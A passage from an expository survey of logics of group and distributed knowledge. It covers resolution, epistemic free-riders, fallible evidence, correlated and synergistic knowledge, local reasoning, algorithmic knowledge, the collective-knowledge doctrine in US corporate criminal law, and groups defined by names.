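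Ågotnes and Wáng conclude that it is a misconception to define distributed knowledge as what the members could learn by communicating. In $DK_G\varphi$, the sentence φ describes the situation before anyone has communicated. They suggest thinking of distributed knowledge instead as the knowledge of a third party who has access to what all the members know. Halpern and Moses had called such an agent the wise man. The device D can be this third party for its sensors, since it has their information and sends none of it back. D knows that y is 0 and that A does not know this, and D's knowledge does not make either fact false. The third-party reading is therefore better for composite agents.

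### Sharing everything at once

Ågotnes and Wáng add the operator $R_G$, which they call resolution, to describe what holds after the members of G have talked. The formula $R_G\varphi$ is true in a world exactly when φ is true in the same world of a new model, where every member of G has the relation $\sim_G$ and all other agents keep their original relations.

After the two sensors resolve their knowledge, each links every world only to itself. So $R_{\{A,B\}}K_A(y = 0)$ is true in world 10, while resolution can never make "y is 0, and A does not know that y is 0" something that A knows. For a member i of G the general rule is

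$R_G K_i\varphi \leftrightarrow DK_G R_G\varphi$

$R_G\varphi$ is equivalent to $\varphi$ when $\varphi$ is a fact that talking does not affect, such as the value of a bit. A member then knows $\varphi$ after resolution exactly when $\varphi$ was distributed knowledge before, so the popular explanation is correct for such facts if resolution is possible. Ågotnes and Wáng assume that whenever one member can tell two worlds apart, some mechanism gives the others the same ability, even if they have no sentences for the difference.

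Resolution also gives the members common knowledge of what they have pooled, because they all now have the same relation. Everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Messages cannot do this in Chandy and Misra's model, where a group of two or more processes can neither gain nor lose common knowledge. If a fact is common knowledge, every process knows that it is, so changing this would take an event of every process at once, but each event belongs to a single process. If two processes send each other their bits, each knows both values once the messages arrive, but the values never become common knowledge. Resolution is a better model of a meeting, where the members learn together and can see that they do, than of processes exchanging messages.

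### Which group knows more

In *Comparing Knowledge*, Baltag and Smets (2025) study sentences of the form $G \preceq H$, which means that group $G$ knows at least as much as group $H$. It is true in a world $w$ if $\sim_H$ links $w$ to every world that $\sim_G$ links it to.

The main example is a box with two coins. Alice learns which side of the first coin is up, Bob learns the same about the second, and Charles learns only whether the two match. Charles corresponds to a third sensor, M, that registers whether x equals y. Any two of the three together know both bits, but none of them knows both alone. A designer can remove any one sensor, but not two, without reducing what the group knows.

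Now suppose it is common knowledge that x and y can never both be 1. The table lists the worlds that each sensor cannot rule out.

| Actual world | A | B | M | Comparison of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00, 01 | 00, 10 | 00 | Neither knows at least as much as the other |
| 01 | 00, 01 | 01 | 01, 10 | B knows more |
| 10 | 10 | 00, 10 | 01, 10 | A knows more |

In world 10, A knows everything, so B adds nothing. Baltag and Smets call such a member an epistemic free-rider. In world 01 the free-rider is A, and in world 00 there is none, because the pair needs what both members know. This is compatible with Chandy and Misra's result that every process adds some distinction to a set it joins, because their result covers all computations and the distinction may be useless in the actual one. An engineer who removes B because it added nothing in one case may therefore reduce what the system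 can know in another.

Comparing agents individually can give a different result from comparing them in groups. In world 10, A knows more than B and more than M, but not more than B and M together. In world 00, A and B are incomparable, but A and M together know the same as B and M together. Baltag and Smets call someone who belongs to two competing groups a double agent. If two committees share a member, the fact that one committee knows at least as much as the other does not show that its remaining members know at least as much as the other's.

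If knowledge satisfies the S5 principles, a group that knows at least as much as another always knows that it does. Suppose that G knows at least as much as H in world w. If G cannot exclude a world v, then H cannot exclude it either, so both groups have the same blocks in v as in w, and G also knows at least as much as H in v. The less informed group may not know how it compares. In world 10, sensor B cannot exclude 00, where A does not know more. In world 00, neither A nor B knows that they are incomparable, because each considers it possible that the other knows more. Baltag and Smets give the example of someone whose data has been hacked, who typically does not know that another person now has all of it.

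The same asymmetry holds between a whole and its part in PADEL. In the cabinet example, sensor F does not know whether device D has F's reading. If a part does know that its whole knows at least as much as it does, this is common knowledge between them, because the whole knows everything the part knows, including this fact, and the same reasoning applies at every further level. Sensor A is inside D in every state of the example, so A and D have this common knowledge.

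### When more evidence means less knowledge

In all these logics, adding members to a group never reduces what it knows, because knowing something means having excluded every alternative. It can if knowledge is fallible. In *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models*, Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025) let agents hold evidence that may be false. An agent believes a claim if some of the agent's evidence, possibly several pieces combined, supports it and is consistent with all the rest. The agent knows the claim if such evidence is also true. Group knowledge is defined the same way, using the evidence of all the members.

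The example is a murder trial. Charles is guilty if he was caught in the act, intended to kill, or both. In fact, both are true. Alice and Bob each have one true and one false piece of evidence.

| | True evidence | False evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | A colleague's testimony that shows intent | A friend's alibi, so he was not caught in the act |
| Bob | A witness who saw him in the act | Forged love letters, so he had no intent |

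Alice knows that Charles is guilty because her evidence of intent is true, implies guilt and is consistent with the alibi. Charles could have intended to kill without being caught in the act. Bob also knows that Charles is guilty, because the witness's statement is true, implies guilt and is consistent with the letters. But the alibi and the letters together imply innocence. Once Alice and Bob pool their evidence, no evidence of guilt is consistent with everything else, so the group does not believe that Charles is guilty, although both members know it.

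Some logicians have treated this as a defect of the definition. Fernández proposed an alternative under which a group knows a claim if true justifications held by its members together imply it, even if other evidence in the pool points the other way. Under this definition, Alice and Bob still know, as a group, that Charles is guilty. Baltag and colleagues reply that the members could not reach this knowledge by talking. Alice cannot tell which of her beliefs are knowledge, so she cannot share only those. The best she can do is share all her evidence. They prove that once everyone does so, each member knows exactly what the group already knew about the facts under their definition.

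Their models also include infallible evidence, which divides the worlds into blocks as a sensor's reading does. Pooling infallible evidence never removes knowledge, so the result does not contradict monotonicity for external knowledge. Nor does a faulty sensor. If A can display 1 when x is 0, a display of 1 guarantees only that A shows 1, and the device that contains A knows this too. But the members of a jury or a company usually base their knowledge on evidence that could mislead, so the group does not always know everything its members know, even if they share everything.

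## Knowledge of a whole that pooling does not give

A device in PADEL can know more than its sensors know together, because its own process distinguishes situations that theirs do not. Other logics specify no extra process. They give every group its own relation instead of calculating one from the members' relations, so a group can tell situations apart even if none of its members can.

### Groups with their own relations

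Baltag and Smets (2010), in *Correlated Knowledge*, define a general epistemic frame as a set of states with an equivalence relation $\sim_U$ for every group $U$ of agents. The relations must meet three conditions:

1. If a group cannot tell two states apart, neither can any of its subgroups.
2. The group of all agents can tell any two different states apart.
3. The empty group cannot tell any states apart.

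The usual knowledge clause then applies to groups as well as to single agents. The first condition, monotonicity for groups, implies that a group can exclude every possibility that any one member can exclude, and it may exclude more. The group therefore knows at least what its members know together. Ordinary distributed knowledge is the special case in which $\sim_U$ equals the intersection of the members' relations.

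*Semi-simplicial Set Models for Distributed Knowledge* (Goubault, Kniazev and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to systems in which some agents may be absent, for example because a process has crashed. In its generalized epistemic frames, $\sim_U$ is symmetric and transitive, but it links a world to itself only if every member of $U$ is present there. These frames keep only the first of the three conditions and add that if two groups are both present in a world, so is their union. An absent agent trivially knows everything, because its relation links the actual world to no world. All agents are present in the examples below, so their relations are equivalence relations.

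### Three sensors and five configurations

Goubault and colleagues give an example with three sensors whose regions overlap. Each sensor counts the targets in its region and records nothing else about them. Suppose each counts exactly one. Some of the sensors may be counting the same target, which leaves five possible configurations:

| Configuration | Targets | Sensors 1 and 2 | Sensors 1 and 3 | Sensors 2 and 3 |
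|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three see one target | 1 | Same | Same | Same |
| Only 1 and 2 share a target | 2 | Same | Different | Different |
| Only 1 and 3 share a target | 2 | Different | Same | Different |
| Only 2 and 3 share a target | 2 | Different | Different | Same |
| No two share a target | 3 | Different | Different | Different |

Each sensor's count is the same in all five configurations, so its relation links all five, and so does the intersection of the three relations. Pooling the counts therefore shows only that there are between one and three targets.

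The example assumes that a group of sensors can jointly determine whether they are all seeing the same target. Sensors 1 and 2 can then tell the first two configurations in the table from the other three, but not from each other. By monotonicity, the three sensors together have the answers of all three pairs, and no two configurations give the same three answers. The answers of two pairs are not always enough, because if sensor 1 shares its target with neither of the others, the two pairs that include it cannot determine whether sensors 2 and 3 share one.

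The three sensors can also calculate the number of targets. They add their counts, subtract one for each pair that shares a target, and add one if all three share it. This gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 in the first configuration, 3 − 1 = 2 in the next three, and 3 in the last.

### Corners, edges and triangles

Goubault and colleagues also describe these models geometrically. Each local state of an agent is a point. A world with two agents is an edge joining their local states, and one with three agents is a triangle. If two triangles share a corner, the agent at that corner cannot tell the two worlds apart. If they share an edge, the two agents at its ends cannot tell the worlds apart even together.

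In a simplicial complex, the usual geometric model, the corners determine the shape. Two corners can have only one edge between them, so two triangles that share two corners also share that edge. Therefore, if neither of two agents can tell two worlds apart, the pair cannot either, as in ordinary pooling.

A semi-simplicial set allows several edges between the same two points, so two triangles can share two corners while each has its own edge between them. The resulting figure has four corners and six edges, one more edge than two triangles joined along an edge. Each triangle represents a world. Neither of the two agents whose corners are shared can tell alone which world is actual, but together they can.

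The model of the three sensors has only three corners, one for each sensor with a count of one. Two edges join each pair of corners, one for "same target" and one for "different targets". These six edges form the sides of five triangles, one for each configuration.

### Joint observations

Baltag and Smets explain where the extra distinctions might come from. On their account, distributed knowledge covers only what members learn by observing separately and then sharing their results. If a group can also make joint observations, it has what they call correlated knowledge.

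In the simplest version of their models, a state is the set of joint results that are possible in it. Suppose two agents each make an observation with the result 0 or 1. In one state the results always match (00 or 11), and in another they always differ (01 or 10). Each agent alone can get 0 or 1 in either state, so neither can tell the states apart, but someone who compares the two results can.

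Quantum physics has examples of this kind. A qubit is a quantum system that gives one of two results when measured. When two qubits are each measured for 0 or 1, their results always agree in the state $|00\rangle + |11\rangle$ and always disagree in the state $|01\rangle + |10\rangle$ (leaving out a constant factor in both). In either state, each qubit by itself is equally likely to give 0 or 1.

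To define what a qubit "knows", Baltag and Smets imagine an observer who has unlimited copies of the state and can make any measurement on that qubit alone. The observer learns the probability of every result. For the first of the two states, they prove that the observers of the two qubits are left with exactly the same possible states, so pooling their information adds nothing. An observer who can measure the qubits together can exclude every state except the actual one. The qubits are entangled, and the whole system contains more information than the two qubits do separately.

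The comparison between correlated and distributed knowledge depends on what an agent's local state includes. Suppose two laboratories each measure one qubit of every pair and keep a numbered log of the results. Ordinary pooling of the logs shows whether the results match. Baltag and Smets get a different answer because their observers share only probabilities. For human observers with good records, correlated knowledge may therefore be just distributed knowledge of a more detailed local state, though only once they have measured the qubits and have logs to pool.

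Ascribing knowledge to quantum systems also has limits when they are supposed to reason about one another. In *Logic meets Wigner's Friend (and their Friends)*, Baltag and Smets (2023) allow such reasoning only within communities of observers where nobody knows that another member's information will be completely erased.

### Patterns of cooperation

A relation for each group does not express how its members cooperate. Three agents, for example, may be able to make joint observations only in pairs, or only all together. In *Synergistic Knowledge*, Cachin, Lehnherr and Studer (2024) therefore ascribe knowledge to agent patterns, which are sets of groups. The pattern {{a}, {b}, {c}} stands for three agents who pool what they know separately. The pattern {{a, b}, {b, c}} adds whatever a and b can find out jointly, and whatever b and c can.

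A pattern $G$ can tell two worlds apart if and only if at least one of the groups in it can. The formula $[G]\varphi$ means that $G$ knows $\varphi$, and it is true at a world when $\varphi$ is true at every world that $G$ cannot tell apart from it.

In the simplest example, processes P and Q each add a value to a shared queue at the same time. Each then knows that its own value is in the queue, but not which value came first. The two possible orders are two edges between the same two points. These orders can be distinguished under the pattern {{P, Q}} but not under {{P}, {Q}}.

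A second example, from Cachin and colleagues, simplifies the problem of the dining cryptographers. Three cryptographers want to find out whether their employer paid for dinner or one of them did, without exposing the one who paid. The model includes only the protocol's coins. Each pair shares a coin that shows 0 or 1, and the employer paid in exactly those worlds where an even number of coins show 1. Any two coins don't settle whether the employer paid, because the third can make the number even or odd, so the pattern must include all three pairs.

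In a third example, three processes must agree on a value, and the process that moves first decides the outcome. The three worlds differ in which process moved first. Their triangles share all three corners and all three edges, so even all the pairs together cannot tell the worlds apart, and only {{a, b, c}} can. Cachin and colleagues use this example to represent the computing result that shared objects able to guarantee agreement between only two processes cannot be combined to guarantee it among three.

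| Example | Corners | Edges | Triangles | Cooperation needed to tell all the worlds apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared queue | 2 | 2 | 0 | The pair |
| Three sensors | 3 | 6 | 5 | All three pairs |
| Cryptographers | 3 | 6 | 8 | All three pairs |
| Who moved first | 3 | 3 | 3 | All three agents at once |

The cryptographers' model has three more triangles than the sensors' model because the coins can fall in any combination. The sensors cannot have exactly two pairs that share a target, because if sensors 1 and 2 see the same target and so do 1 and 3, then 2 and 3 do too.

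The proof system for patterns, called Syn, has the usual principles of knowledge, restricted to agents that are present. Two further axioms relate patterns to each other:

- $[G]\varphi \to [H]\varphi$ if every group in $G$ is also in $H$.
- $[G \cup \{B\}]\varphi \to [G]\varphi$ if B is part of a group that is already in $G$.

The first axiom ensures that adding groups to a pattern never removes knowledge, and the second ensures that adding part of a listed group adds no knowledge. Together they imply monotonicity. If $B$ is part of a group in $G$, then $[\{B\}]\varphi$ implies $[G \cup \{B\}]\varphi$ by the first axiom, which implies $[G]\varphi$ by the second. Another axiom implies that when all agents are present, a pattern that lists the group of all agents knows every true sentence. Cachin and colleagues prove that the system is sound and complete.

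A pattern does not represent whether its groups can communicate with each other. If c can tell two worlds apart but has no connection to a or b, adding {c} to a pattern still makes it more knowledgeable. Cachin and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming for modelling networks and leave finding a better relation to future work.

### An unlisted member

One might object that the extra information is in the queue, not in the pair of processes. On this view, someone who says that P and Q together know more than they can pool has left the queue out of the group.

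Formally, one can always add such a member. In *Knowledge and simplicial complexes* (2020), van Ditmarsch and colleagues add a group to a model as one more agent. With $n$ agents, this produces at most $2^n - 1$ agents, one for each non-empty group. If the new agent for $U$ has the relation $\sim_U$, pooling its information with the members' gives exactly $\sim_U$, because by monotonicity the new agent can already draw every distinction the members can. Any knowledge the group has beyond what its members can pool thus becomes ordinary distributed knowledge of a larger group.

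This description is also natural for the queue, whose local state includes the order of the values. In PADEL, a machine that contains P, Q and the queue therefore knows the order. In their longer examples, Cachin and colleagues interpret synergy as access to a shared object.

In other cases, a more detailed local state makes the extra member unnecessary. If both members of a pair see the coin they share, as in the cryptographers' original protocol, the coin is part of their local states and pooling is enough. Cachin and colleagues also suggest modelling a buyer and a seller who learn only from a shared contract whether the offer covers the price. But if each party's local state includes its own figure, they can work this out by pooling the two figures.

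Adding an extra member still does not specify who can use its information. Suppose a safe opens only when two people turn their keys at the same time. A pattern that contains the pair expresses that the two people can get at the information inside together and that neither can alone. Listing the safe as an agent accounts for the information but does not express this condition on access.

The objection is weakest for entangled qubits, because no third object holds the missing information. One can add an agent with the same relation as the pair, but this agent is only the pair under another name. So if physical systems can have knowledge in the external sense, entangled qubits are the best case for a whole that knows more than its parts can pool.

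### A difference that formulas do not reveal

Even so, no formula built only from basic facts and what groups know can distinguish the two kinds of model. Goubault and colleagues prove this with a bisimulation, a way of matching the worlds of two models. Matched worlds must have the same basic facts. If a group cannot tell world w from world v in one model, then in the other model it must be unable to tell any match of w from at least one match of v. Matched worlds therefore satisfy the same formulas of this kind.

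The proof turns any model with group relations into one with ordinary pooling. The worlds of the new model are paths through the old one. Each step of a path leads from one world to another and is labeled with a largest possible group that cannot tell those two worlds apart. In the new model, a group cannot tell two paths apart if one can be changed into the other by adding and removing steps whose labels include all the group's members.

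The paths form a tree, so only one route without backtracking connects any two of them. If no member of a group can tell two paths apart, every step of that route must be labelled with each member, and hence with the whole group. So the group cannot tell the paths apart either, and its relation is the intersection of its members' relations.

For the queue, this produces an infinite branching tree. A simpler model also works, which keeps only the paths where every step changes the order of the values and no two steps in a row carry the same name. These paths form an endless chain:

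```
… P first ──P── Q first ──Q── P first ──P── Q first ──Q── P first …
```

No two worlds in the chain are linked for both P and Q, so ordinary pooling is enough to tell them all apart. Geometrically, the two edges of the original model form a circle, and the chain winds around it endlessly. Goubault and colleagues compare such a case to an infinite helix above a circle.

The chain can also close after four worlds, giving the same pattern as the two sensors that read x and y, in a language whose only basic sentence is "x equals y". Here P and Q each hold a private bit, and P's value came first if and only if the bits are equal.

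The same device works for the three sensors. In each pair, each sensor gets a bit, and the two bits are equal if and only if the two sensors see the same target. Each sensor holds two bits, one for each pair it belongs to. Each of the five configurations allows eight assignments of bits, which gives 40 worlds. A single sensor's bits are compatible with all five configurations, and the bits of two sensors show only whether those two share a target. The general construction would produce an infinite tree, which is a practical reason to keep the model with five worlds.

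Because of this result, ordinary pooling needs no axioms beyond those for models with group relations. Baltag and Smets reach the same conclusion for systems in which all agents are present. So the logic of distributed knowledge can neither prove nor refute the claim that a whole knows only what its parts know together.

But the result does not show that the sensors actually hold the private bits. The two models describe machines that an engineer would have to build differently. If the sensors hold such bits, a controller can work out the configuration once each sensor sends it what it has. If they hold only their counts, the controller cannot work out the configuration from what they send, and the engineer has to build something that compares the targets.

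Baltag and Smets use a richer language that can express the difference, adding sentences for the results of separate and joint observations. It can express that the same separate results are compatible with different joint results, as in the example where results either match or differ. This is never true if group knowledge is just pooled knowledge. Private bits cannot reproduce it, because these models define what a group can tell apart by the results it can observe, so an agent cannot hold a bit that its observations do not show. Giedra and Alonderis (2019), in *Automated Proof Search System For Logic Of Correlated Knowledge*, give a procedure that decides whether a formula of this language is valid if there are finitely many agents, observations and results.

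## Wholes whose parts do not share what they know

Joint observation can give a whole more knowledge than its parts could get by pooling what they know. But some wholes seem to know less than their parts do, for example when an organization's departments keep separate files or an AI system's subagents work in separate contexts. The main objection to monotonicity of information, the principle that a whole knows whatever its parts know, is that a whole can contain a part without having access to what that part knows.

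### The access objection

The argument has three premises:

1. An agent knows a fact only if it can use it, for example to answer a question or choose an action.
2. A whole can use a fact that a part knows only if something carries the information from that part to whatever produces the whole's answers and actions.
3. A whole can contain a part without any such connection.

A part can therefore know something its whole does not. For example, an accountant who hides a theft knows about it, but her company does not, because the information does not reach the manager who makes the company's decisions.

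Defenders of monotonicity can reject the first premise, because an agent can have external knowledge that it cannot use. A register can know the prime factors of the number it holds without being able to find them, and a company can know about a theft in the same sense.

This reply shows that lack of access does not refute monotonicity, but it does not establish monotonicity, which also requires the assumption that the whole's local state includes those of its parts. An engineer who counts only a device's register as its local state would reject that assumption.

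Another drawback of the reply is that "the company knew" no longer implies that the company could have acted. *Reasoning About Knowledge* gives the example of a database program that must answer "Yes" if it knows φ, "No" if it knows that φ is false, and "I don't know" otherwise. To run this program, the database must compute which case applies.

### A mind as a society

Marvin Minsky used the phrase "society of mind" for the view that a mind consists of many simpler agents. Doyle (1983), in *A Society of Mind*, gave a formal model in which the state of each subagent is part of the state of the whole agent. A subagent can have a wrong or incomplete view of what another subagent holds. Subagents influence each other only through connections that the model specifies, so they don't share anything just by belonging to the same agent.

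Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, turned the idea into a logic of local reasoning. In an ordinary model, an agent in state $s$ has a single set of states that it considers possible. Here it has a collection of sets, $C_i(s)$, with one set for each frame of mind. A frame can represent one person's outlook on a particular issue, or a separate member of the society. There are two kinds of belief:

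- The agent believes φ, written $B_i\varphi$, if φ is true throughout at least one set in $C_i(s)$.
- The agent implicitly believes φ, written $L_i\varphi$, if φ is true in every state that belongs to all the sets in $C_i(s)$.

Suppose a bank consists of a teller and a compliance officer. Let p be "the customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash" and q be "a report is due". The teller saw the withdrawal but does not know the rule. The officer knows that if p then q, but has not heard about the withdrawal.

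| State | p | q | Does the teller consider it possible? | Does the officer consider it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | True | False | Yes | No |
| 3 | False | True | No | Yes |
| 4 | False | False | No | Yes |

The bank believes p because the teller does, and "if p then q" because the officer does. It does not believe q, because q is false in state 2, which the teller cannot exclude, and in state 4, which the officer cannot exclude. But the bank implicitly believes q, because q is true in state 1, the only state that neither can exclude.

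Reasoning within each frame is still perfect. The agent believes every logical truth and everything that follows from any single belief, and fails only to combine beliefs from different frames. *Reasoning About Knowledge* notes that requiring a frame that combines what the others contain restores the missing inferences. Formally, it is enough that for any two sets in the collection, some set in the collection lies inside their intersection. In the bank, the combining frame could be a clerk who receives both the teller's records and the officer's rules.

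The textbook also mentions a stricter notion, under which an agent knows only what all its frames support. The table compares the three notions.

| φ must be true in | What the bank believes about p and q | Does the whole believe whatever one part believes? | Does it combine its parts' beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state of some frame | p; if p then q | Yes | No |
| Every state common to all frames | p and q | Yes | Yes |
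| Every state of every frame | Only logical truths | No | No |

So local reasoning answers only part of the access objection. A whole no longer has to combine what its parts believe, but monotonicity remains, so a company still believes that there was a theft if only the guilty accountant does. The strict notion avoids this result, but it also removes everything that only the manager believes. Someone who presses the objection wants to count only the frames that control a particular decision. The logic cannot single these out, because $C_i(s)$ does not label its sets and $B_i\varphi$ does not indicate which frame supports φ.

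### When the parts contradict each other

The logic allows an agent to believe both p and not-p. The textbook's example is a politician who believes in a balanced budget in one frame of mind and in a large increase in spending in another. In an ordinary model, an agent with contradictory beliefs considers no state possible, and therefore believes everything. With separate frames of mind, the agent does not believe everything, or even "p and not-p", unless one of its frames is empty. The later journal version, Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), rules out empty frames.

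Pooling removes this protection. If one frame supports p and another supports not-p, no state belongs to both. Every sentence is then true in all the common states, because there are none, so the agent implicitly believes everything, including things no part has evidence for.

This can happen even if no two parts contradict each other. Suppose the bank also has an auditor who mistakenly believes that no report is due and so considers only states 2 and 4 possible. Any two of the three employees have exactly one state in common:

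- The teller and the officer would conclude that a report is due.
- The teller and the auditor would conclude that the customer made the withdrawal but no report is due.
- The officer and the auditor would conclude that the customer did not make the withdrawal.

No state is common to all three. What the employees conclude therefore depends on who talks to whom, and the implicit belief of the whole bank is useless. Requiring a frame that combines the others would be worse, because one frame would then be empty and the bank would believe everything outright.

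None of this affects external knowledge, because every frame then contains the actual state, and so does their intersection.

An agent may also be unaware that its frames conflict. *Reasoning About Knowledge* calls an agent narrow-minded if, in each frame, it takes that frame to be the only one it has. Such an agent always believes its beliefs are consistent, even when they are not. It also believes that it draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, although it may never combine p with "if p then q".

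### Knowledge that an agent can compute

Combining information also takes computation, and an agent may lack an algorithm for it. Halpern and colleagues therefore define algorithmic knowledge. They divide an agent's local state into an algorithm and the remaining data. The algorithm takes a sentence φ and the data as input, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent algorithmically knows φ, written $X_i\varphi$, if the algorithm returns "Yes". "No" means that the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false, and "?" means that the algorithm cannot determine whether the agent knows φ.

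The local state has to include the algorithm because the agent must have the right program at the right time. The existence of a correct program is not enough, since for any single yes-or-no question, either a program that always outputs "Yes" or one that always outputs "No" gives the right answer.

The definition allows the algorithm to be wrong, so algorithmic knowledge is, strictly speaking, a kind of belief. An algorithm is sound if it outputs "Yes" only when the agent knows φ in the external sense, and "No" only when the agent does not. With a sound algorithm, $X_i\varphi$ implies $K_i\varphi$. The converse can fail, since an algorithm that always outputs "?" is sound. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends the framework to randomized algorithms that are sometimes wrong, and treats their answers as evidence.

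Encryption shows the difference between the two kinds of knowledge. Suppose two agents receive the same encrypted message, but only one has the key. The message determines its content, so both agents know the content externally, but only the agent with the key can compute it efficiently.

The same distinction applies to wholes and parts. Suppose company C's data include the complete state of accountant A, but C's algorithm consults only the manager. When asked about the theft, A's algorithm outputs "Yes" and C's outputs "?". Then $K_C\varphi$ is true but $X_C\varphi$ is false. Monotonicity holds for external knowledge but fails for algorithmic knowledge, so both sides of the access dispute can be right about the company.

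A designer can restore monotonicity by having C run each part's algorithm and output "Yes" if any of them does, and "?" otherwise. C's algorithm is then sound if the parts' algorithms are. But this gives C only what at least one part can compute. In the bank example, C outputs "?" for q unless it also draws conclusions from several parts' answers. A computer may be able to run its parts' algorithms, but a company has to ask its employees, who can refuse or lie.

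Designers often leave information unused on purpose. For example, a sender waiting for an acknowledgement may receive a message from a third agent that already implies delivery. Halpern and colleagues note that the sender normally does not check for this. When its designer says that the sender stops "once it knows", "knows" usually refers to the particular test in the program.

### Adding up what employees know

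Courts must decide what a whole knows when a company is accused of an offence that requires knowledge. Under the principle of *respondeat superior*, a company is liable for what employees do within the scope of their employment and at least partly for its benefit. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) explain in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that American prosecutors who rely on this principle must prove that at least one employee satisfied every element of the crime, including the required state of mind.

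The best-known departure from this rule is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Federal regulations required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that amount by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank did not report the withdrawals until May 1985, after receiving a grand jury subpoena. To convict, the jury had to find that the bank knew of the reporting requirement and willfully violated it.

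The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any employee knew within the scope of employment. This is belief in some frame, limited to what employees learn at work. The judge also attributed distributed knowledge to the bank by adding that its knowledge is "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If employees A, B and C each knew a different part of the requirement, the bank knew all of it.

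The bank objected to the addition, arguing that a company does not know something merely because one part of it has half the information and another part has the other half. It said the instruction invited the jury to convict it for negligently maintaining a poor communications network. In formal terms, the bank denied that it knew everything that followed from the intersection.

The First Circuit upheld the instruction as "not only proper but necessary". It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge into compartments and cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single person had all the information. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* gives the policy argument that, without the doctrine, managers could avoid liability by separating employees so that none of them knew enough. Critics reply that the doctrine punishes carelessness as if it were knowledge. Weinstein and Ball (1994), quoted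 in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, object that it lets prosecutors charge companies for acts "committed negligently or recklessly".

The conviction may not have depended on pooling. A former teller testified that head teller Patricia Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Nyquist and colleagues therefore think the court's finding of willfulness rested on an individual employee, although the jury acquitted Murphy of aiding the violations. The judge had also allowed the jury to find willfulness from the bank's flagrant indifference to its obligations, but she did not tell it to add up employees' intentions.

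### How later courts limited the doctrine

Nyquist and colleagues illustrate the later disputes with a company that certifies to a government agency that it has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee A signs the certificate without knowing about a conflict, and employee B knows about the conflict but not about the certificate. Together they know that the company has made a false statement, but neither lied.

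If A sincerely believes there is no conflict, pooling everything the two believe produces a contradiction. The doctrine avoids this by pooling only what they know, which is that A signed the certificate and that the conflict exists.

Several courts have attributed employees' distributed knowledge of facts to their company, but required a single employee to have the culpable state of mind. In *First Equity* (1988), a New York federal court accepted that a company may have the collective knowledge of its employees, but held that it does not follow that the company has a culpable state of mind "possessed by no single employee". A Pennsylvania court reached a similar conclusion in *LBS Bank* (1990).

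The D.C. Circuit (2010) went further in a civil case against SAIC, a contractor that had promised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it would avoid conflicts of interest. The court held that "collective knowledge" does not meet the knowledge standard of the False Claims Act, the statute on fraudulent claims for government money. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011), the court overturned a $6.49 million verdict and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had given a collective knowledge instruction. The government might have won without that instruction, since the evidence could have supported a finding that SAIC knowingly made false claims.

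In 2015, a court let an indictment of Pacific Gas and Electric stand even though prosecutors had told the grand jury that the company could act willfully through all its employees. But the judge later told the trial jury that it had to find that a particular employee had acted willfully. The Justice Department has also moved away from the doctrine. In December 2025, senior officials said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they can also charge an individual whose conduct they can attribute to the company.

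The law may treat a company differently if it separates its employees deliberately. Courts in False Claims Act cases have recognized that a plaintiff could, in theory, prove deliberate indifference if a company's structure prevented it from learning the relevant facts. Such a claim depends on why the company failed to combine the information, and neither distributed knowledge nor local reasoning represents that reason.

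Legal scholars have proposed alternatives to counting employees' knowledge. In *Corporate Criminal Minds*, Diamantis (2016) proposes that juries treat a company as a single agent and infer its state of mind from its conduct and circumstances, as they do with people. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis (2019) makes a company's knowledge depend on its effort to manage information and on how similar companies would perform with the same information. The article opens by asking whether someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has at least five dollars, a question the amounts are enough to answer once someone adds them up.

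| Position | Formal notion | Does the company know that its certificate is false? |
|---|---|---|
| One employee must know everything | Belief in some frame | No |
| The company knows the sum of what its employees know | Distributed knowledge | Yes |
| Knowledge depends on effort and obviousness | Closest to algorithmic knowledge | It depends on the company's effort and on whether similar companies would have connected the two facts |

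Unlike the last position, algorithmic knowledge depends on the algorithm an agent actually has, so a company could avoid knowing about its conflicts by never setting up a procedure to check for them. A comparison with similar companies removes this advantage because it also takes into account the procedures those companies use.

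## Wholes that do not know who their members are

In PADEL a whole always knows which agents are inside it, and ordinary operators for group knowledge apply to a list of members that is the same in every world. For many groups, though, membership is uncertain. Nobody has a complete list of the bot accounts on a social network, and a computer in an unreliable network may not know which other computers still work correctly. Logicians call such groups intensional, because they are defined by a property that different agents can have in different worlds.

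### Names that change their bearers

In the logic that Grove and Halpern (1993) introduced in *Naming and Identity in Epistemic Logics Part I*, formulas refer to names instead of agents. A model still has agents with indistinguishability relations, but it also has a function μ, which assigns to each world $w$ and name $n$ the set $\mu(w,n)$ of agents that bear the name there. The set can have one member, several or none. There are two knowledge operators:

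- $E_n\varphi$, "everyone named n knows φ", is true in $w$ if every agent in $\mu(w,n)$ knows φ in $w$.
- $S_n\varphi$, "someone named n knows φ", is true in $w$ if at least one agent in $\mu(w,n)$ knows φ in $w$.

If n named A and B in every world, $S_n\varphi$ would mean $K_A\varphi \vee K_B\varphi$. When n names different individuals in different worlds, no list of individuals can replace n, as an example with two worlds shows. Suppose sensor A reads a bit x, sensor B does not, and a device uses A when x is 1 and B when x is 0. Let n be "the sensor in use".

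| World | Sensor in use | Does A know x? | Does B know x? | Does the sensor in use know x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | A | Yes | No | Yes |
| x = 0 | B | Yes | No | No |

A list that includes A gives the wrong answer when x is 0, because A knows that x is 0 but the sensor in use does not. A list without A gives the wrong answer when x is 1, because only A knows that x is 1.

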